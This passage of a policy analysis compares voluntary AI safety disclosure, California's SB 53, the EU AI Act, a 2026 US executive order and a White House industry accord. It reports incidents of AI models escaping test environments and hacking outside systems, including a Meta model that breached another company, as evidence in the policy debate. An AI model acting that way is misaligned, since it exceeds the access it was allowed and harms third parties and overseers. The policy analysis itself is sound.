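# Voluntary disclosure and mandatory oversight as AI companies' responses to risk

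## Voluntary disclosure, binding rules and oversight: what each involves

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, know more than anyone else about what those models can do and where they fail. As worry about the risks has grown, they have published information about the dangers of their own models. They have also supported or opposed laws that would require them to publish this information or would let an outside body check it.

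Disclosing safety information is different from supporting binding rules, but the two are easy to confuse because the same company often does both and speaks of "transparency" in both cases. A company can publish a long safety report without accepting any rule, or endorse a bill without disclosing anything new about its models.

The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Laws often identify them by how much computation was used to train them. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations.

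### The documents and the audit

When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card describing that model at a single point in time. The card reports the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added.

A safety framework is a standing policy that lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describes what the developer will do if it finds them. The developer writes the framework and can change it.

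An incident report explains how a particular event happened, such as a model breaking into a system it was not authorized to access. It may go to the public, to the victim or only to a regulator. Legal deadlines for reporting, where they exist, vary considerably. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of rules and proposals, found a limit of 72 hours in New York's law and a range of two to fifteen days, depending on severity, in the European Union's code of practice.

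In an audit, an outsider examines a company's conduct against a standard, so the result depends heavily on which standard is used. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), though according to Latham & Watkins (2026) the requirement doesn't start until January 2028. The auditor must confirm that a company complies with its own published framework, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it.

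### Five questions

A company can publish information, support a law that compels publication, or submit to checks by an oversight body. Unlike the other two, supporting a law produces no information on its own. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed parts of a bill in Congress that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI could withdraw that support at any time, and the bill would bind OpenAI and its competitors, including any that opposed it, only if Congress passed it.

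So the useful comparison is between voluntary publication and the effects of a law in force. Some laws create only a duty to disclose, while others create oversight, meaning checks by a body that the company does not control and that can demand information, verify it or order a change. California's SB 53 is an example of a disclosure duty. The clearest case of oversight is the EU AI Act, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces for general-purpose models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) dates the Office's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) covers them article by article.

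| | Publishing by choice | Duty to disclose (SB 53) | Oversight (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the content? | The company | The law sets the headings and the company fills them in | The AI Office can ask for what it wants to see |
| Who sets the deadline? | The company | The law | The law and the AI Office |
| Who verifies? | Nobody, unless the company invites someone | Nobody as a matter of routine | The AI Office, or experts it appoints |
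| What if the statement is false or missing? | Criticism, and possibly a consumer-protection case | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can the company withdraw? | Yes, at any time | No, though it can rewrite its own framework | Only by leaving the EU market |

Consumer-protection law gives even a voluntary statement some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) notes that the agency has treated broken public promises as deceptive before. A company therefore runs more legal risk by lying than by staying silent, because if it never promised to publish a test result, it breaks no promise by withholding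 it.

The AI Office does not routinely use all the powers described in the EU column. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" the Office's first tool of choice and says the formal powers are for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

Some arrangements fall between voluntary disclosure and mandatory oversight. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing unit in the US Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from five developers before release. This is real verification, because a government tester may well catch an error that the developer missed. But the developer can decline the next test, and the agreement gives the tester no authority to delay a release. The same is true of an auditor that a company chooses to hire.

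### One test result under each arrangement

Suppose a developer tests its new model a month before release to see whether it can guide an untrained person through a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The model does better than the developer expected.

If publication is voluntary, the company decides what happens to the result. It may publish the score with the full method, only a sentence saying that the risk remains acceptable, or nothing. It may also publish two months after the launch. Withholding some details can be reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model can help attackers is itself useful to them. The companies' 2023 promise to the White House allowed for this by covering dangerous-capability tests only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". But the company alone judges what is responsible, so outsiders cannot tell whether it left something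 out for safety or to avoid embarrassment.

The company's endorsement of a disclosure bill would not change this result. The bill may pass next year, fail, or pass without its most important provision. SB 53 gained a requirement to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 but lost it before the final vote, according to CSIS.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its assessment results no later than the day it releases the model. The developer may redact parts for reasons such as public safety or trade secrets, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer that knowingly makes a false statement can face a penalty. These requirements are much firmer than a promise, but nobody reruns the tests, and the duty to publish covers only the assessments that the company carries out under its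 own framework, so a test that the framework leaves out may never produce anything to publish.

In the EU, regulators can learn about a model before its release. Developers have to notify the Commission once they know they are building one of the most advanced models. As Christoph sets out, the AI Office can then demand the company's records. If the records leave doubt, it can evaluate the model itself, with independent experts and access that extends to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require new safeguards or, in extreme cases, have the model withdrawn from the market. But the Office's findings do not automatically reach anyone else. Christoph lists no power to publish them, so a citizen could know less about a closely supervised model than about one whose maker wrote a frank system card.

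### From the 2023 commitments to the Accord of 2026

The voluntary approach took its present form on 21 July 2023, when seven companies made promises at the White House. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined in September.

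The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has eight items. They include having insiders and outsiders test a model by trying to make it misbehave, sharing information about risks with governments and other companies, and protecting the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. In the sixth item, the company promises to publish a report for each significant new public release, covering its safety evaluations, the model's limitations, the model's effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the best model the company already had.

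The companies also state in the text that they intend the promises to hold "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", which makes the promises a stopgap. The July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), referred to "laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement" still to come. Ben Buchanan, who helped write it, told Sanger (2026) that the drafters knew in 2023 that pledges alone would not be enough, and that President Biden followed up with an executive order for that reason. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Congress has passed no equivalent, so on a plain reading the stopgap is still in place at the federal level more than three years later. The drafters' doubts do not prove that voluntary promises cannot do the job of a law.

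California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 proposal by Senator Scott Wiener, would instead have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down the models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

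In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted safety protocols with enforceable consequences. But he rejected this bill's design, which he said lacked an empirical basis. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, whether or not anyone deployed it in a risky setting.

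SB 53, also by Wiener, became law exactly a year later. It dropped the shutdown requirement and the oversight board but kept a duty to disclose. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires audits. In CSIS's reading, the most demanding state proposals failed, and those that mirrored what companies already did became law. SB 53 is a small example of this, since a company can meet its reporting duty by putting the required information in its system card.

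The federal government kept to voluntary arrangements in 2026, even as its concern grew. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House briefly considered requiring a government review before release. The result was the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that nothing in the section on early access authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)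 was still asking the president, in a coalition letter, to publish the framework.

Although federal policy was voluntary, the government could still impose binding restrictions. Ten days after the order, it used export controls to cut off non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises on internal controls and outside audits. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no deadline for the auditors to finish. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that OpenAI partly backs and that has been before Congress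 since July, would put audits and incident reports into federal law.

### What it would take for one to replace the other

Voluntary disclosure can fall short of a binding rule by omitting information, reaching fewer people, arriving too late or offering less assurance that it is true. Any one of these failures can occur without the others. A company might publish all its good results but omit a bad one. It might also tell a government tester what it does not tell the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Commerce Department's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave officials access to new models but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. An accurate account of a break-in is of little use to the victim if it arrives three months late. A report that is complete, public and prompt can still be inaccurate.

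Whether voluntary disclosure can replace a binding rule also depends on the rule. It has a fair chance in principle of replacing SB 53, which lets companies write their own frameworks and provides for no one to check the results. If a developer voluntarily published everything, on time and honestly, the statute would add little except a penalty for stopping. Replacing the EU's powers would be much harder, because a company cannot independently verify its own disclosures, and publishing information cannot substitute for an order to withdraw a model.

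## The case for relying on voluntary disclosure and self-regulation

Supporters of the voluntary approach can accept that a regulator can do some things a company's own report cannot. They argue that the drawbacks of binding rules outweigh their benefits while the technology is changing this fast. They also expect companies with reputations to protect to do much of what a good rule would require.

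The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the Accord, President Trump promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". According to WHDH's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as he gathers with tech executives*, he told reporters that the executives "understand that they have to self-police" and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump's advisers on the subject include Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, according to The New Indian Express's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders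 meet* (2026).

The administration has not ruled out legislation. In September, Vice President JD Vance questioned why leading AI companies were asking the government to regulate them, but he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks and keep the country ahead of China (IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026)). The companies do not all agree either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that month for leading firms to slow development, while Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

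### Speed, expertise and the lead over China

Companies add new capabilities faster than agencies can write rules. BBB National Programs accepts this in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), although it wants more than voluntary review. Rules that specify technical details are especially likely to become outdated. SB 53's computing threshold, for example, could miss a developer that reached the same capability with less computation. A company that regulates itself can change its tests the same week it notices a new risk.

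The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the Accord partly for this flexibility. The National Law Review similarly argues that a legal requirement to have effective controls and independent testing may last longer than a regulation on how to build a model. But Congress could pass that requirement and leave the methods open. The argument from speed is therefore much stronger against detailed technical rules than against a short statute that requires companies to report what they found.

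Supporters also point out that the companies have the expertise. The engineers who trained a model know its weaknesses, and a government agency would have to hire or borrow such people. This is a good reason to let companies design and run most of the tests, but a weaker reason to accept their account of the results, because outsiders know less about the model and would find it hard to notice what a company left out.

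Another worry is that if a law prescribes a report's headings, staff may spend their time filling them with cautious, lawyer-approved sentences instead of looking for dangers that no heading covers. Cato warns more generally that rules imposed before any harm has occurred tend to be too prescriptive and can damage innovation. The risk of wasted paperwork is real, but a voluntary report can also be long and uninformative, and its author can leave out the awkward headings.

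The argument about China is that delaying American releases could shrink the US lead. In July 2026 Zuckerberg objected to government reviews of 30 or 60 days, calling this "quite a meaningful amount of time" in such a fast-moving field (Quartz, 2026). In August he wrote that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported this alongside the observation that technology leads can last only weeks. If a US company were two months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, a 30-day wait would use up half of that lead.

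This calculation assumes that the review delays the release. The delay is smaller if officials examine the model while the company is still preparing its launch. The argument also applies only to rules that make a company wait. The summary that SB 53 requires on release day takes staff time but imposes no waiting period.

### Zuckerberg's argument from the balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg gives a further reason to distrust central oversight in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on 10 August 2026. He proposes a "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability, would be most dangerous in the hands of a few institutions, however well they meant. He writes that "hoping that an absolute power will benevolently provide for humanity" has not worked in the past.

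Zuckerberg's essay acknowledges the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, and AI systems escaping human control, according to *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026). His remedy is to distribute AI so widely that people, businesses, governments and competing AI systems can check one another. To prevent people from making weapons, he would regulate the physical production of harmful materials more tightly and leave the models' capabilities largely unrestricted.

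Mark Zuckerberg has proposed that developers share intermediate training checkpoints, which are saved versions of an unfinished model, so that officials could protect critical infrastructure without delaying the model's launch. He has also proposed that Meta's independent board approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them (The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Lays Out Vision For 'Personal Superintelligence'*).

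Sharing checkpoints could reduce delay because the government would review a model while the company is still developing it. But an unfinished model may lack abilities that later training adds, so officials could clear a checkpoint and still be surprised by the finished product's abilities.

The wider argument works best against giving a regulator the power to block releases, because that does concentrate authority, but it works poorly against a duty to publish. People and rival companies can check a powerful developer only if they know what its models do, so a balance of power seems to require more disclosure than companies must provide today.

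It is also unclear whether Meta would keep its promises. Frazier (2026), in *Manifesto Destiny*, an otherwise sympathetic commentary for Cato, notes that Facebook once let users vote on some policies but later ended the scheme. Frazier adds that the Oversight Board, the independent body Meta set up to review its content decisions, has largely fallen short of expectations. A critic in Tech Policy Press finds the appeal to balanced power hard to reconcile with the tens of millions of dollars Meta is spending against candidates who favour AI regulation.

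The essay also came at an awkward time, days after news that a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). The model had gained internet access during a cybersecurity test because an outside contractor had set up the test incorrectly. Meta disclosed the breach, which supports the case for voluntary reporting, but the breach also showed that a company's internal precautions can fail without anyone intending harm.

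### Early access under the order of June 2026

The administration has based two main policy instruments on these ideas. Trump signed the earlier one, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. In the order's opening section, the White House refuses to hold back innovation "with overly burdensome regulation".

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, first runs classified benchmarks on a model. The NSA's director determines whether it is a "covered frontier model". If the developer agrees, the government then gets early access for up to 30 days. Trusted partners receive the model next, so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and the general release follows.

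The length of the window was a compromise. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had planned to sign the draft in late May but postponed it after objections from the industry, including from Sacks, a consultant told PPC Land (2026). A defender of the compromise could argue that a voluntary scheme has to attract participants, and that the government would have learned nothing from a 90-day window that every developer declined, though a critic could see the companies as setting the terms of their own inspection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the signed order an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

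The order changed the government's role without compelling companies to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Such evaluations give the government information it might otherwise get only after a model is released to the public.

The details were due by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). On 4 August officials presented a finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration then decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its main terms from press reports and people familiar with the process:

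- It covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said that it clearly defines neither condition.
- Companies should submit a model as close to launch-ready as possible. This is nearly the opposite of the early checkpoints that Zuckerberg proposed six days later.
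- Officials from several parts of the administration run the review. They keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it in detail and limit use by the company's own employees.
- Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside it.

Exempting open-weight models spares their developers a review, but some of these developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight releases that, according to Nolan, worry Washington most.

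The NSA has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass published tests and attackers could learn from them. The case for withholding which models qualify, or who the trusted partners are, seems weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours enforceable federal rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work".

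Opponents of heavy regulation also complained. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's policy. He has a point, because an unpublished understanding may not limit what officials can ask for the way a published law does. Supporters of voluntary arrangements often miss this. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work in public.

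The order also does not settle what happens when a review finds something alarming. Officials can ask the developer to wait, and the developer can refuse. But after the export controls on Anthropic's models that month, a developer thinking of refusing has to consider government powers that are not in the order.

### The four layers of the Accord

The other instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

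Suppose a model in training starts probing computers outside its test environment. Under the Accord, the company's internal controls should detect this. An internal team checks that the detection worked and that engineers fixed the problem. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the whole system of controls, monitoring and detection works. An independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and makes sure management deals with whatever they found.

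Banks and public companies already use this structure. The reason, according to the National Law Review, is that "management should not be the only party determining whether management's controls are working". A board committee also matters because the hardest safety decisions can cost money. A safety team that wants to delay a profitable launch is more likely to succeed if directors have read its findings.

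The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed on some dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. SpaceX was now listed in place of xAI. The table shows the deadlines Stan lists alongside the questions that remain.

| Layer | Milestone | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How demanding the minimum is, and whether all six companies share it |
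| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can hold up a release |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what the auditor tests and when the work must end |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What it must do about a serious problem |

The wording for the board committee is softer than the rest. According to the White House statement that CNA (2026) quotes, the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet, but they agreed to hire the auditor without that qualifier.

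The Accord sets no qualifications or independence standard for auditors, and each company chooses and pays its own. Cato sees this freedom as an advantage because companies can pick a technically skilled auditor without waiting for a government licence. The National Law Review accepts that such an auditor can do meaningful work but thinks the result's credibility will depend on safeguards nobody has written yet. New California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors may supply some of these safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

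The scope of the audit is just as uncertain. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, in which the signatories promise an assessment of whether the controls are "operating as intended". Read literally, this measures a company against its own intentions. A company that intended to monitor only for chemical weapons, and did so reliably, could get a clean report on that control while missing many other risks. Illinois's mandatory audit has a similar weakness, so making an audit compulsory would not fix the problem.

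The board committee reads the reports, and the company does not have to show them to anyone else. The Accord is therefore a form of self-regulation that may produce no public disclosure. If a company announced that it had passed its audit, outsiders would have no way of knowing what the auditor had examined or how serious the remaining problems were. The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for failing or skipping the audit and names no supervising agency.

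### Enforcing a promise that nobody had to make

To address the lack of a penalty in voluntary schemes, Cato points to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can punish companies for breaking public promises. Cato also expects audits to help after an accident, because courts could use the audit record to distinguish recklessness or negligence from a problem nobody could have foreseen.

This could work better for some promises than for others. An investigator could quickly find out whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December, so the December milestones made the Accord easier to enforce than it was in September. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the signatories' word, and Cato itself asks which agency or document would decide that. The FTC has already acted against companies such as DoNotPay and Air AI over unsubstantiated claims about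 AI, as BBB National Programs notes, but a claim about a product's performance is easier to test than one about the quality of internal safeguards.

Enforcement would also depend on the administration's willingness to act. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the milestones. He will know the commitments well, but he would have to bring a case against companies that the president has praised for policing themselves.

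Cato's larger concern is that enforcement might go too far. The Accord sets out the companies' duties but no limits on the government's response. Cato asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether a bad one could lead to export controls of the kind Anthropic faced. Cato considers such wide discretion "ripe for abuse". A law could be more burdensome than the Accord and still give companies more certainty about enforcement.

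### Objections and replies

Ben Buchanan's doubt that the 2023 pledges would be enough on their own applies to the Accord too. A defender of the Accord can fairly reply that its structure goes further than those pledges, since it adds a standing external audit and makes directors responsible for following up. But the newer text is weaker in that the 2023 promises were an explicit stopgap, whereas the Accord says only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Zuckerberg has called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, and Amodei said after the meeting that how to address the risks was still under discussion (Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*).

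BBB National Programs distinguishes review from accountability. In a review, such as the one under the June order, a company and the government exchange information and learn about a risk. Accountability usually also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to check a company's conduct against its commitments. BBB National Programs wants an independent body to provide these, somewhere between a company's own promises and formal regulation, as happens in advertising and financial reporting. It runs self-regulation programmes, so it has an interest in this answer, but the distinction is still valid. It made the argument in June, before the Accord existed. The Accord provides a form of independent evaluation and includes a promise to develop common standards, but it does not require transparency.

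A defender of self-regulation might cite OpenAI's decision, the day before the signing, to halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". The decision is evidence that a company can put safety ahead of a launch when no law requires it, but outsiders cannot tell from it how often OpenAI faces such a choice and launches anyway.

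Self-regulation also binds only the companies that join. Cato asks what would happen if a new frontier developer ignored the Accord. Courts might come to treat the four layers as the industry's standard of care, which would give them some force against outsiders, but that would take lawsuits and time. Smaller companies have no say in standards that may eventually govern them. This weakens the common argument that legislation entrenches the largest companies, because rules that six large companies write for themselves could easily do the same.

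The signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards also carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Companies are more exposed to that accusation when they agree among themselves to slow down than when they all obey the same statute.

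## The case for making disclosure a legal duty

Some people who think AI changes too fast for detailed technical rules still want disclosure to be compulsory, because companies with a duty to publish can still decide how to build their models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for this reason.

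California tried the idea first. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom sought advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group's June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommends a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would have to publish information about their systems, policymakers would set clear standards for it, and outsiders would have ways to check it. The group found "systemic opacity in key areas" and no agreed industry norms on transparency. It did not endorse any particular bill.

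The working group also compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. This is a reason to require AI companies to publish their internal findings, though it doesn't show that they are hiding anything similar.

SB 53 followed three months later. In its findings, legislators accept much of the case for self-regulation and acknowledge that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, as "an industry best practice". But they object that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, so they call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The findings include no figures, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had made the same complaint that summer about model cards (also called system cards), saying that developers were inconsistent about what the cards included,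 when they published them and whether they published them at all.

### What a duty could add

A legal duty to disclose could make AI models easier to compare. If one developer reports that its model helped novices through a difficult laboratory step in 40% of attempts, while another writes only that its model is safe, a reader may well conclude that the first model is more dangerous, when its developer has simply been more open. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, warns that uneven model cards can create this false impression.

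SB 53 only partly fixes this. According to the committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Under the bill, one company could summarise results from a laboratory trial with novices and another from a multiple-choice quiz. To compare the models, readers would need results from the same tests, and someone other than the companies would probably have to choose those tests.

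A legal duty also covers companies that would otherwise publish little. The Accord binds only the six companies that signed it, whereas SB 53 applies to developers above a certain size whether or not they agree to it.

A third argument is that competition discourages voluntary disclosure. In a letter supporting the bill, which the Assembly committee reproduced, Anthropic warned that companies "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" as they compete. A company that publishes an alarming test result may lose customers to a rival that ran the same test and kept quiet. Requiring both to publish removes the rival's advantage. Anthropic had an interest in this argument, since it already published most of what the bill required and its rivals might have had to do more. The argument is still sound, but only if the law requires informative reports, because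 a rival that can comply with two vague paragraphs keeps most of its advantage.

The fourth argument is that disclosure produces evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report on how to implement SB 53, starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, serious harm may come first. The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma, because companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and legislators learn from the results before deciding what else to require.

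This is an attractive answer to the argument from speed because it makes ignorance a reason to pass a modest law now instead of none. But it works only if the right information reaches the people who write the next law. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

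California is already considering further AI safety rules. On 18 November 2026 Newsom recommended wider incident reporting, baseline safety standards set by the state and independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). He had recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The recommendations came after dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. This fits the idea that a first law leads to a better second one, but it isn't clear how much of the evidence came from SB 53 reports and how much from the news.

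The main texts in favour of this approach are not independent of one another. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California Report and *Trust but Verify*. Cuéllar co-led the first, contributed to the second and has since joined Anthropic. One of the second report's advisers now works at OpenAI, and one of its writers works at the state office that receives SB 53 reports. Rishi Bommasani, the California Report's other lead writer, is also a vice chair of the EU working group on transparency, as CSIS notes. The arguments may still be right, but the agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it looks.

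### Whom SB 53 covers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, or has started training one and intends to use that much computation. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

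Most of the demanding duties fall on large developers. Smaller ones must report serious incidents and publish a short notice with each new model, giving its release date, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions, and the developer's website and a way to get in touch. They also may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the clause on civil penalties names only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that ignores these duties faces no fine under it.

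Outsiders cannot easily tell which developers SB 53 covers. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above the threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Anthropic has no model on that list, yet its letter described SB 53 as a law that would govern developers like itself. So public estimates probably miss some covered models, and the law relies on developers to recognise that it applies to them.

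SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. A single incident must have the potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover fraud against individual users, bias or most harm to mental health.

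### What the public sees

A large developer must publish a safety framework that addresses ten topics, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from its internal use of models. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why it made the change.

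The California law's most important requirement is that a developer write, implement and "comply with" its framework. If a company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons and then skips the test, it has broken the law. This is an improvement on a voluntary policy. But the law doesn't set a minimum for what companies must promise, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. The duty to explain changes makes it visible when a company weakens its promises, but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

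A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. In the same report, it must state how much outside evaluators were involved and what else it did under its framework.

The report is due when the developer "deploys" a model, meaning it makes the model available to third parties for use. A company does not have to publish a report on a model that it keeps for its own staff or shares with outsiders mainly for testing. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish risk assessments for internal models too. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no major developer was doing this in mid-2025.

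### What only the state sees

The final law instead requires a large developer to give the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must limit access to staff who need to know.

Incident reports are also confidential. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the office. The report needs to include only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only the reports from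 developers.

The state's public records law doesn't apply to incident reports, internal-use summaries or employee reports. The office and the attorney general may share incident and employee reports with legislators, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, each must also produce a combined, anonymised annual summary for the legislature and governor. The law doesn't require a developer to notify the victim of an incident.

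Under SB 53, the public cannot read the reports most likely to contain bad news. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a new incident report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. But it weakens the claim that the law lets outsiders judge companies. If three developers have incidents in a year, a customer reading the combined summary won't learn which developers they were.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

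Four kinds of event qualify:

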